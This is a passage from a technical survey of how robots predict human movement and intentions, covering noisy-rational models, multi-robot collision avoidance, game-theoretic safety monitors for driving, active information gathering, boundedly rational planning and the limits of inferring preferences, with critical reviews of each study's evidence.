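The 16 walks are also too few to test the 1% threshold. If the true risk of a collision were 10% per walk, the robot would still have an 18.5% chance of completing all 16 without one. To rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence, it would have to complete about 300 walks without a collision. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside for the quadcopter or be startled by it. This matches the robot's assumption that people ignore it, but the test doesn't show how the method performs when people react.

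Bajcsy also describes a demonstration with a real quadcopter and one pedestrian, who turned to avoid a spill that the robot did not know about. With a low fixed β, the quadcopter made a sudden, unnecessarily large detour. With β fixed at 20, it kept predicting that the person would walk straight on, and it nearly hit them. When it adapted β, it made a small correction and passed safely. The demonstration shows that the system works on real hardware in real time, but a single encounter can't show how often it would fail.

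### Several robots and several people

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extend the method to groups. Predicting everyone's movements jointly would quickly become impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. They therefore predict each person separately and combine the risks as if people moved independently:

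P(collision with anyone) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a collision with person i at a given moment. If two people each pose a risk of 0.6%, the combined risk is 1.2% and the planner rejects the position, but Lu and colleagues' simpler rule would accept it.

People do not move independently, since they step around one another and walk in groups. Bajcsy and colleagues rely on β to compensate. When two people swerve to avoid each other, neither is taking the best route to their goal, so the robot becomes less confident in its model of both and gives them more room. It adjusts only after they have begun to swerve, so it cannot anticipate the manoeuvre.

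The robots avoid one another by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first robot plans its route around the people and the fixed obstacles, and ignores the other robots. It then shares its route and tracking error bound with the others. The next robot treats that route as a moving obstacle, plans around it and shares its own, and so on down the order. Each robot therefore solves only its own planning problem. Planning jointly for five robots that each move in three dimensions would mean searching in fifteen dimensions.

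Under this arrangement, the robots lower in the order make all the detours, even when a small change by one above them would save more time overall. The robots also need a fast and reliable connection, because a robot can't plan around another robot without knowing its latest route. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest enlarging the tracking error bound to allow for delays.

A laboratory test of the system used two quadcopters and two volunteers, who had to pass each other while walking to different places. As the volunteers moved around each other, the predictions spread out and the quadcopters left the volunteers more space. One quadcopter waited until a volunteer had gone by. Once the volunteers had passed each other, the predictions narrowed again and both quadcopters flew on to their goals.

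A larger test simulated five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25 by 20 metre area of the Berkeley campus. All five robots reached their goals safely, and the whole run took 98 seconds. Each robot needed about 0.23 seconds to compute a plan, and its place in the planning order did not significantly affect this time.

Prediction was the slowest part of the system. Making ten predictions one after another would take about 1.5 seconds, so they would be out of date for most of the 2 seconds they covered. Bajcsy and colleagues note that a computer can make the predictions in parallel, and a later method by Lu and colleagues makes each one much faster.

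The simulation is weak evidence of safety around real crowds. Its pedestrians followed simple rules that steered them towards their goals and away from one another and from the robots. The pedestrians therefore helped avoid collisions, although the robots' predictions did not account for pedestrians avoiding them.

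## What if the person reacts to the robot?

In most of the models so far, the person's action values do not depend on the robot, so the modelled person walks or drives as if the robot were not there. Real people step aside, slow down, or speed up to get past first. A robot that does not predict these reactions can stop completely in a crowd, even if its predictions are otherwise good.

### The freezing robot problem

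Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

Uncertainty about where people will go seems to be the reason a planner can find no safe position in a crowd. Suppose the crowd has one person per square metre, and the quadcopter has no idea where each of them will be in a few seconds. It needs to keep clear a square 81 centimetres on each side, and wherever it plans to be, that square has about a 48% chance of containing someone. A planner that allows at most a 1% chance therefore rejects every position.

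But Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with uncertainty or with how well the robot predicts each person. Suppose a robot meets two people walking side by side down a corridor, and knows exactly how they would walk if the corridor were empty. Those two paths leave no gap wide enough for the robot, so it has to stop or back away, though in practice one of the two would probably move over. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of each individual if its planner has no model of cooperation.

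*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* tested this in 488 runs. The best planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, so that each path could bend around the others, and allowed for several possible goals per person. At a density of about one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

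The joint predictions in that study came from Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting curves. A noisy-rational model can also represent reactions if the person's action values depend on what the robot does. The person's best action and the robot's best plan then depend on each other, and game theory offers several ways to solve this circular problem.

### Leaders and followers

Tian and colleagues let one of the two drivers go first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a trajectory while anticipating the response, and a follower then plans around the leader's choice. The human driver can have either role. A follower takes the robot's trajectory u_R as given:

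P(u_H | x, u_R; β) ∝ exp(βR_H(x, u_H, u_R))

A leader expects the robot to reply with its own best trajectory u_R\*, which depends on what the leader does:

P(u_H | x; β) ∝ exp(βR_H(x, u_H, u_R\*(x, u_H)))

Here u_H is the person's trajectory over the next 2 seconds and R_H is its total reward. The reward is higher when the person drives near the speed limit, moves smoothly, follows the lane, makes progress and avoids collisions. Tian and colleagues learned the weight of each aim from recorded human driving.

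The robot infers the role and β together, using Bayes' rule on the last 2 seconds of driving. For example, suppose a robot car wants to merge in front of a human driver, who can slow down, keep the same speed, or drift out of the lane. Let these options have rewards of −1, −4 and −6 for a follower, who expects the robot to merge, and −1, 0 and −6 for a leader, who expects the robot to give way. At β = 1, a follower slows down 95% of the time and a leader 27%.

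The table shows the robot's beliefs after one observation if it starts with equal probabilities for the two roles and for the three values of β that Tian and colleagues use.

| What the driver does | Follower | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 79% | 26% | 40% | 33% |
| Keeps the same speed | 15% | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Drifts out of the lane | 54% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

It makes sense for a follower to slow down and for a leader to keep speed, so the robot learns the driver's role from either action without losing confidence in its model. Drifting makes sense in neither role, so β falls to its lowest value.

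If the robot's model instead assumed that the driver ignores the robot, a driver who slowed down to be polite would seem to be making a mistake. With rewards of −1, 0 and −6, the robot's belief in β = 0.1 would rise from 33% to 58% and its belief in β = 20 would fall almost to zero, so it would become more cautious.

### From likely trajectories to an interval

The robot averages over its belief about the role and β, then drops the unlikely trajectories, using the earlier cut-off of 0.001. From the rest, it takes the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate at any moment. These bounds give an uncertainty interval for each of the driver's two controls.

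Suppose the robot is confident that the driver is a follower, and the driver brakes at between 1 and 4 metres per second squared in every remaining trajectory. The acceleration interval is then −4 to −1. If the driver starts to behave unpredictably, trajectories in which the driver speeds up become likely enough to keep, and the upper bound might rise to +3.

The same bounds apply throughout the 2 seconds, so the robot also guards against hard braking at moments when no likely trajectory includes it. Bajcsy notes that time-varying bounds are possible but take more computation.

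The cut-off applies to each trajectory separately, so the interval has no stated failure probability. Using the full range between the bounds recovers some of the dropped probability, because many of the dropped trajectories will lie within it.

### The backward reachable tube

The interval is an input to a safety monitor, a program that takes over from the robot's ordinary planner when a collision could become unavoidable. The monitor detects this using a backward reachable tube, which contains all the states from which a collision cannot be ruled out within a given time, even if the robot does its best to avoid it. A forward reachable set covers only where the person could go, and does not account for the robot's ability to get out of the way.

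Tian and colleagues compute the tube as a game between two opponents. A function ℓ(x) is zero or negative when the cars are in collision and positive otherwise. The computation starts with V = ℓ at the end of the 2 seconds and works backwards in time with the equation

min{∂V/∂τ + max min ∇V · f(x, u_H, u_R), ℓ(x) − V} = 0

where f describes how the two cars move. The inner minimum is over the person's controls and the outer maximum over the robot's, so the robot picks its best escape against the most dangerous thing the person could do. The term ℓ(x) − V ensures that a collision at any moment counts, even if the cars have separated again by the end. The tube consists of all states where V is zero or negative.

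The inner minimum ranges over the person's controls in the uncertainty interval. If the interval leaves the person fewer controls, the worst of them is no more dangerous than before. V therefore stays the same or rises, and the tube stays the same or shrinks.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. A robot car has just merged, and a human driver is approaching from behind at 5 metres per second more than the robot's speed. The human can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and the robot at up to 2. The table gives the gap the robot needs to avoid a collision for the next 2 seconds.

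| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Human may speed up as much as possible, robot keeps its speed | 16 m |
| Human may speed up as much as possible, robot accelerates away | 12 m |
| Human brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more, robot accelerates away | 4.2 m |

The second row is for the worst-case tube, and the third is for the tube with narrower bounds. With a gap of 10 metres, a worst-case monitor would take over from the planner, but one that assumes the driver will brake would not.

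The 2-second limit is a weakness of both tubes. A gap of 13 metres is outside the worst-case tube, but if the human keeps accelerating as hard as possible, the cars collide after 2.14 seconds. The robot recomputes its bounds continually, but by the time the gap enters the tube, it may be too late for the robot to avoid a collision.

The equation takes too long to solve while driving, because the state has five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed. Tian and colleagues therefore compute tubes for many bounds in advance, and the robot looks up the tube that matches its current interval.

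### How well did the monitor work?

Tian and colleagues compared the narrowed tube with the worst-case tube in simulated roundabout merges and highway lane changes. The simulated drivers either played the leader–follower game perfectly, played it with errors, or were distracted and held their controls constant. Each test had 20 interactions. The last column shows how much more reward the robot earned with the narrowed tube.

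| Setting | Driver | Overrides, worst-case tube | Overrides, narrowed tube | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| | Fits it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway | Fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| | Fits it with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

There were no collisions with either tube. When the driver fitted the model, the monitor intervened far less often. With a distracted driver, it went back to being almost as cautious as the worst-case version, as it should.

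The units of the override figures are unclear. Tian and colleagues define them as the average number of time steps per run in which the monitor was in control. But they also describe the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 at the roundabout as about 20% fewer activations, which makes sense only if the figures are percentages of each run. Either way, overrides there fell by 80% in relative terms.

Two further tests at the roundabout show why the method needs both β and the game:

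- **Without β.** The robot inferred the driver's role but always trusted the game model. With distracted drivers, the collision figure rose from 0 to 25. Tian and colleagues define this measure as a number of interactions, but there were only 20 per test, so 25 must be a percentage, or 5 collisions in 20. The bounds had left out controls that the driver was using.
- **Without the game.** The robot inferred β but assumed that the driver ignored it. With drivers who fitted the game model, there were no collisions, but the override figure was 24.7, slightly above the worst-case tube's 23.3. The robot took the drivers' reactions to it as a sign that its model was wrong.

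These results are good evidence of how the method works, but with only 20 interactions per test, they are weak evidence of its safety. Even if a test had no collisions, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The best results also come from drivers simulated with the same game the robot used to predict them.

The robot's ordinary planner was deliberately imperfect. It always assumed that the human was a follower, although the simulation assigned the game-playing drivers' roles at random. The planner therefore sometimes wrongly predicted that the other car would make room, and the monitor had to handle those errors.

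### Replaying real traffic

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. For comparison, they computed a smallest tube from the lowest and highest controls the other driver used in the next 2 seconds. A real robot could not compute this tube because it would have to know the future.

The narrowed tube was much closer than the worst-case tube to the size of the smallest tube, and it flagged significantly fewer interactions as unsafe. It was still larger on average than the smallest tube, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it preserves safety. The average is limited evidence of this, because a set can be larger on average and still leave out what the driver did in some interactions.

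The drivers often entered even the smallest tube, so their manoeuvres would have triggered the monitor although it had the exact range of controls that the other driver would use. One reason is that the calculation assumes the other driver will use the most dangerous control in that range, while people count on each other not to. Both cars also followed their recorded paths, so the replay could not show how the other driver would have responded to an override.

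### Planning around the robot's own safety override

Another way to reduce overrides is to keep the worst-case monitor and have the planner account for it, as Hu and colleagues do in SHARP. Their monitor, called a shield, checks each planned action against everything the person could physically do. If any of the person's actions could take the cars out of the safe set, the shield replaces the planned action with a safe one, such as hard braking or a swerve.

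An ordinary planner doesn't account for the shield. It may plan to overtake close beside another car, which sets off the shield and leaves the robot to try again from a worse position. SHARP uses a noisy-rational model to predict the driver's likely actions, works out where the shield would intervene, and weighs those interventions when it chooses a route. In one highway simulation, the robot predicted that the driver ahead would move to the right lane, waited behind in the left lane, and overtook once there was room.

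These methods use the noisy-rational model differently. In SHARP, a bad prediction can make the robot's route inefficient, but the shield still protects the robot as long as the person stays within the assumed physical limits. In the method of Tian and colleagues, the model also determines what the monitor guards against, so a bad prediction can cause a collision, but the robot can make manoeuvres that a worst-case monitor would forbid.

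SHARP assumes that the other driver does not react to the robot, so reactions show up only as a lower β. Hu and colleagues say that ignoring reactions can limit its performance. They compared SHARP with a planner that tried to avoid collisions but didn't anticipate the shield, and SHARP did better in 50 simulations with a driver who did react. They also tested both planners on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using 50 trajectories for overtaking and 50 for a junction. There, SHARP reduced the penalty score for the robot's driving by at least 16% on average.

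### Acting in order to learn

If people react to the robot, it can also learn about them by giving them something to react to. Suppose the robot is behind another car and thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. While the robot stays behind, both kinds of driver behave the same way, so it learns nothing. If the robot then edges towards the next lane, an attentive driver would make room 80% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. If the driver makes room, the probability that they are attentive rises from 50% to 89%. If not, it falls to 18%.

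Control theorists call this dual control, because the robot's actions both pursue its goal and gather information. One way to achieve it is to reward the robot directly for reducing its uncertainty. The designer then has to decide how heavily to weight that reward, and a poor choice can make the robot probe too much or too little.

Hu and Fisac avoid this choice. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures and computes how the robot's belief about the person would change along each branch. Information counts in this calculation only because it lets the robot choose better actions later, so the robot probes when doing so lowers the expected cost of its route. The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the planner lets it branch only for the first few.

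In one simulated run, a robot with this planner overtook another car in 6 seconds. A robot that inferred the driver's intentions but did not probe was still stuck behind the car after 10 seconds, because it had not learned that the driver was willing to make room. The freezing robot problem can therefore occur with only one other car. In another run, the driver's preferred lane changed partway through, and all the planners that did not probe caused a collision.

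Hu and Fisac also simulated a pedestrian at a junction without traffic signals. The pedestrian might expect the robot car to act in its own interest, expect the worst from it, expect the best from it, or ignore it. The robot treated all four as equally likely at first, and identified the right one quickly enough to pass safely in each of the four runs shown. But the planner penalised collisions rather than ruling them out. In 100 runs at each planner setting, the collision rate stayed below 15%, which is lower than for the planners that did not probe but far too high for a real car.

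*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) adds a shield and makes the planner anticipate it, as in SHARP. The new planner had no collisions in 50 simulated highway runs and 50 at a junction. Its driving penalty scores were 19% and 25% lower than those of the earlier planner when tuned for safety. The simulated people did not follow the planner's model of them, which makes the test fairer.

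They also replayed 50 highway trajectories from the Waymo dataset. Every planner had a shield this time, so none caused a collision.

| Planner | Driving cost |
|---|---|
| Probes and anticipates the shield | 1.09 |
| Probes when this lowers the expected cost | 1.35 |
| Probes for an information reward | 1.57 |
| Three planners that do not probe | 1.81 to 1.89 |

The difference between 1.35 and 1.81 was statistically significant, but the difference between the two ways of probing was not (p = 0.12). A recorded driver cannot respond to a probe, so this test removes much of the benefit the method is designed to provide.

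Hu, Isele and colleagues ran the planner on one-tenth-scale model cars, on a track with lanes only 1.5 times as wide as a car. A computer drove the other car and gave way with a probability that varied between runs. In one set of comparison runs, the robot that did not probe stayed too cautious to overtake. The robot that probed without anticipating its shield wobbled when the shield activated, while the robot that probed and anticipated its shield overtook smoothly. All the runs were safe, but there were only five per planner and none involved a human driver.

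The planner's computation grows exponentially with the number of people nearby, so it is not yet practical in the dense crowds where freezing is most likely. It also optimises only the robot's own objective. If a robot car edges towards a driver's lane to gain information and the driver brakes, the planner does not count the driver's delay. Hu, Isele and colleagues suggest extending the method to take other people's interests into account.

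## What if people's mistakes are not random noise?

The noisy-rational model draws each of a person's actions at random, so a mistake at one moment doesn't make another more likely at the next. But real mistakes usually have causes, such as not thinking far enough ahead, false beliefs about how things work, or habit, so people tend to repeat them.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the goal and β are fixed, the noisy-rational probability of an action depends only on the current state, so the model still predicts B on the fifth day.

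Suppose the walk takes 12 minutes by A, 10 by B and 13 by C, and β is 2 per minute. The model assigns probabilities of 1.8% to A, 98.0% to B and 0.2% to C. The 95% set contains only B, so it leaves out the route this person takes every day.

A robot that infers β would notice that its model is failing. If it starts with equal belief in β = 2 and β = 0.1, after four days it is almost certain that β is 0.1. It now predicts A with probability 32%, B with 39% and C with 29%, so the 95% set contains all three routes. That set is safe but far too wide for someone so predictable. The robot still considers B the most likely route, because no value of β can make a longer route more likely than a shorter one.

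Such errors may not show up in averages. If 2% of commuters always take A and the rest always take B, a set containing only B is right for 98% of trips but always wrong for the 2% who take A.

Repeated errors also add up over time, but in the model they cancel out. Someone who always drifts to the left can therefore end up far from the predicted positions, like the person in the earlier example who walked straight ahead between two known goals.

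### Learning a person's habits

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the noisy-rational formula to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do in every state, and J(π) is the average total reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less. The modelled person picks a policy once and keeps to it. The robot uses this distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, so each action it sees changes its prediction of later actions.

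The commuter shows the effect in a simplified form. Suppose everyone has a usual route, which they take on 96% of days, and they take each of the other two routes on 2%. At first, the probability that A is this person's usual route is 1.8%, as above. It rises to 47% after one day on route A and to 98% after two. On the fifth day the model gives A a probability of 96%, and the 95% set contains only A. (The full model would start with a lower probability for A, because J counts the two wasted minutes every day.)

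Most tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that turns a few random numbers into a policy, so that different numbers produce different habits. The training rewards policies that do well at the task and differ from one another. They then generate thousands of examples of these policies' behaviour and train a second network to predict each action from the ones before it. Neither network needs human data, provided the designer knows the reward.

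They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted a player's next action no better than random guessing. The policy model was nearly as accurate as a network trained to imitate other people playing in the same kitchens, although it could learn about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. When a player repeated the same poor move in the same situation, the policy model learned to predict it, while the noisy-rational model kept predicting a different one.

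This is strong evidence that real people's errors repeat in ways that a robot can learn. It doesn't show how well the policy model would produce uncertainty intervals, because the test measured how well the models predicted single actions on average. The rules of the game also made the players' aim clear, whereas the aims of most people a robot meets are not clear.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a smaller change, replacing the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. A robot could then predict that someone will walk erratically beside a noticeboard and purposefully in the rest of the corridor. This widens the interval only where the person is careless, but it does not predict which way they will err.

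A robot that learns a person's habits has to observe a mistake before it can predict that the person will repeat it. With a model of what causes the mistake, the robot might predict it the first time.

### People who plan only a little way ahead

People often make mistakes because they stop planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a maze puzzle in which an agent tries to reach one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may use its first key as soon as it can, because this brings it closer to the gem, and then have no key for the second door.

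In this model, a person alternates between thinking and acting. Each time they think, they explore a limited number of possible future states and make a plan to reach a promising one. They then carry out the plan, and think again when they finish it or when something unexpected happens. The limit on each search varies at random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely.

The search is noisy too. The person picks the next state s to consider with probability

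P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal. This is the noisy-rational formula with β = 1/γ, but here the randomness is in the person's thinking. Once they have a plan, they follow it exactly, so a single bad decision can lead to a whole series of poor actions.

To infer the goal, the observer keeps a collection of hypotheses about what the person wants and is planning to do. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works as follows:

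1. Create a set of hypotheses with equal weights. Draw a goal for each from the prior, and leave its plan empty.
2. Move each hypothesis forward by one step. If its plan has run out or doesn't cover the current state, run the limited search to extend it.
3. Compare the state that each hypothesis predicts with the one observed, and multiply its weight by the probability of that observation.
4. If a few hypotheses now hold most of the weight, copy the likely ones and drop the unlikely ones. Then try changes to the copies, such as a different goal or a new plan from the point where the old one stopped matching the person's path.
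5. Add up the weights for each goal to get its probability, and return to step 2 when the next observation arrives.

Step 2 saves most of the computation. The usual method must compute the value of every action in every state for every goal before interpreting anything. This algorithm extends a plan only when a hypothesis requires it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with a standard noisy-rational one on four tasks. They also tested a second version of the standard algorithm, which had the unfair advantage of using advance knowledge of the states the agent would visit to concentrate its computation there. The table shows how often each algorithm ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

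| Task | Limited planning | Noisy-rational | Noisy-rational, told the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The new algorithm did much better than the ordinary baseline on the three larger tasks. The baseline's scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty match random guessing, because its computation was still far from finished. Those results reflect how much computation full planning takes, so they aren't evidence that the noisy-rational model describes people badly. The baseline that knew the states was more accurate than the new algorithm at this point on all four tasks, but a quarter of the way along the path, the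 new algorithm was ahead of it on three of them, with 74% against 44% for the keys and gems.

Most of the paths in these tests came from computer agents, and the non-optimal ones came from the same limited-planning model that the algorithm assumes. In a smaller test on paths from five people, again after three quarters of the path, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the keys and gems and 73% for the blocks.

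The new algorithm also matched human judgement better. Eight people watched ten paths in the maze and guessed the goal as the agent moved. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the new algorithm's and 0.51 with those of the better-informed baseline. In one case, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The baseline kept favouring the wrong gem because undoing earlier moves is not very surprising if actions are noisy.

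A robot could run the hypothesised plans forward to predict where someone will go, but the tested version takes 0.86 to 28 seconds per step, which is too slow for avoiding a person who is walking. It also has to be given a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement for the block-spelling task by proposing words that would complete the letters stacked so far and dropping those that would make the person's moves irrational. This version combines limited planning with noisy-rational choice of actions. Its guesses matched those of 100 participants slightly better than an exact calculation over hundreds of words did, and the match was closest when it kept only two hypotheses at a time.

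### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Planning too little is only one kind of mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the limited-planning model so that it covers three:

- **Goals.** At each step, there is a small chance that the person confuses the goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". They may notice and correct this later.
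- **Plans.** The person searches only a limited number of states, as before.
- **Actions.** There is a small chance that the person does something other than what they planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

The differences matter for prediction because some of these mistakes last longer than others. A slip of the hand lasts one step, while a bad plan can continue until the person reaches, for example, a locked door. A robot that could tell them apart would widen its interval briefly after a slip, and after a planning mistake it would expect the person to keep following the bad plan.

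Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people make these distinctions when they judge others. In the maze, 18 participants watched 16 paths and guessed which gem the agent wanted. When an agent wasted a key on the first of two doors, participants recognised at once that it wanted the gem behind the doors, even though it could no longer reach it. The noisy-rational model instead lowered the probability of that gem and raised the probability of the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

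With the blocks, 27 participants guessed which of five words an agent was spelling. After seeing "paer", they were confident that the agent was spelling "pear". The noisy-rational model rated "reap" more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from there. Across all paths, the full model's correlation with people's average guesses was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for any simpler model.

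For slips in the maze, though, the models with only action noise did slightly better than the full one. With the blocks, the noisy-rational model also matched people well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. Random noise therefore describes short mistakes reasonably well but long ones poorly. All the models' parameters were fitted to the participants' answers. Like the earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues, this one compared the models with human opinion, so it doesn't measure how well they predict what people do next.

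### False beliefs about how things work

A person can also plan well but make mistakes because they misunderstand the situation. For example, a driver who overestimates the grip of an icy road will brake too late at every bend. A noisy-rational model treats each instance of late braking as an independent random error, but someone who knows what the driver believes can predict that it will happen again at the next bend.

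Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. They assume that the person follows the noisy-rational formula, but with action values that depend on what the person thinks will happen:

Q(x,u) = average of [R(x,u,x′) + γV(x′)] over the outcomes x′ that the person expects

Here R is the reward for a step, V is the value of the state it leads to, and γ is now a discount on future rewards. The algorithm searches for the expectations that would make the observed actions most likely. It needs examples of the person working towards goals that the researchers already know.

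Watching someone pursue a single goal isn't enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If someone keeps steering towards a wall while trying to reach a door, a belief that every action leads to the door would perfectly explain their behaviour. Reddy and colleagues rule out such explanations by using several goals, since the same belief then has to explain all the person's attempts. They can also require the inferred belief to stay close to what the actions really do.

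In a simulation, the algorithm correctly inferred the beliefs of a user who ignored inertia and expected an object to stop as soon as they released the controls. In a later test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a player pressed a button, the assistance system inferred what they expected to happen and chose the action that came closest to producing it.

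With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale. These results are good evidence that the assistance is useful. They are weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs are correct, because the assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft may be easier to land whatever the player believes.

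The method requires known goals, which is the main obstacle to using it in a robot among strangers. It suits someone who operates the same machine every day better than a pedestrian the robot sees for ten seconds. The models of belief in these tests were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

### When the formula causes the error

Sometimes the person makes no mistake, and the systematic error is in the formula, as in the earlier example of near-duplicate headings. *LESS is More* corrects this by dividing each option's weight by the amount of similarity it has to all the options on the list, including itself:

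P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ,ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its reward, and s measures how similar two trajectories are. The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′. If three trajectories are identical and unlike all the others, each gets a third of its usual weight, so together they count as one.

In the example, the extra headings near east lowered the probability of north to 6.1%. That probability returns to 9.4% if the model treats the three eastern headings as identical and all the others as distinct.

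An online study tested the correction with 77 people, who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. Some saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them chose the left. The others saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. Given the first group's preferences, the noisy-rational formula predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, while the corrected formula predicts 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could be anywhere between about 25% and 57%.

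The correction also affects what a robot infers. In tests, a robot arm could compare a person's demonstration with only a sample of the possible movements. With samples of up to 100 movements, the corrected formula generally gave more consistent results than the ordinary one when the robot learned from a single demonstration. When the robot combined demonstrations from 12 people, the corrected formula was less consistent. The designer must also choose which features make two movements similar, and a poor choice can bring the original problem back.

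### Separate noise for the plan and its execution

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) keeps the noisy-rational formula but applies it at two levels. The goal is for a robot arm to learn a household task from one to three demonstrations. For example, the person might be trying to put the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A model that processes images and text proposes possible aims as short computer programs, and a planner scores how rational the demonstration would be for each one.

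The score has two rationality coefficients. One describes how well the person chooses a plan, such as putting a mug straight onto a coaster or pulling the coaster closer first. The other describes how efficiently they carry it out. A person who chooses a roundabout plan but moves precisely has a low coefficient for the plan and a high one for the execution. With a single β, the robot would have to treat this person the same as someone who chose the best plan but carried it out clumsily.

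The probability of a plan π depends on how costly it is to carry out:

P(π) ∝ exp(−β_plan F(π)), where F(π) = −(1/β_traj) log(average of exp(−β_traj C))

C is the cost of one way of carrying out the plan, and the average is over all the ways the planner proposes, with impossible ones contributing zero. F is therefore lower for plans with many low-cost ways to succeed. Suppose both coefficients are 1. One plan has a cost of 2 however the person does it. Another has a cost of 1 for one in ten of the proposed ways and 5 for the rest. The values of F are 2 and 3.15, so the model gives the first plan a probability of 76%, even though the second can be done at a lower cost.

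Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks. On the 25 tasks mainly about where and in what order to move objects, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the model had to propose a program without the rationality score. On a real robot arm, the method identified the correct aim for three of four tasks from one demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's aim in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the score.

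These results show that considering whether an action would have been sensible helps a robot work out what someone wants, but not that two coefficients are better than one, because the comparison removed the entire score. The method also keeps only the best explanation at the end, discarding the uncertainty about the others that a robot would need for an interval.

### Preference or mistake?

All these methods have to assume something about either the person's aims or their mistakes. Reddy and colleagues also tested an algorithm for learning the reward and the person's false beliefs at the same time. It did better than guessing, but much worse than an algorithm that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

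Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem has no general solution. They split behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The commuter who always takes route A could be any of these people:

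- Someone who wants to get to work quickly and takes A out of habit.
- Someone who enjoys route A and is choosing perfectly.
- Someone who wants the longest possible walk and fails to notice that C is longer.
- Someone who has no preference at all and just takes A.

More data does not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then the different explanations fit equally well.

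Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not single out the realistic one. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. An explanation in which the person wants exactly what they do needs hardly anything more, so it is among the simplest. So is one in which the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses the worst action. A realistic account is longer because it must also specify when each bias occurs and how strong it is. It is also about as long as an account in which the person has the opposite wishes and the opposite biases.

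The argument is weaker where it relies on program length, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude unsuitable languages only by appealing to what seems reasonable. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. The basic ambiguity does not depend on either point.

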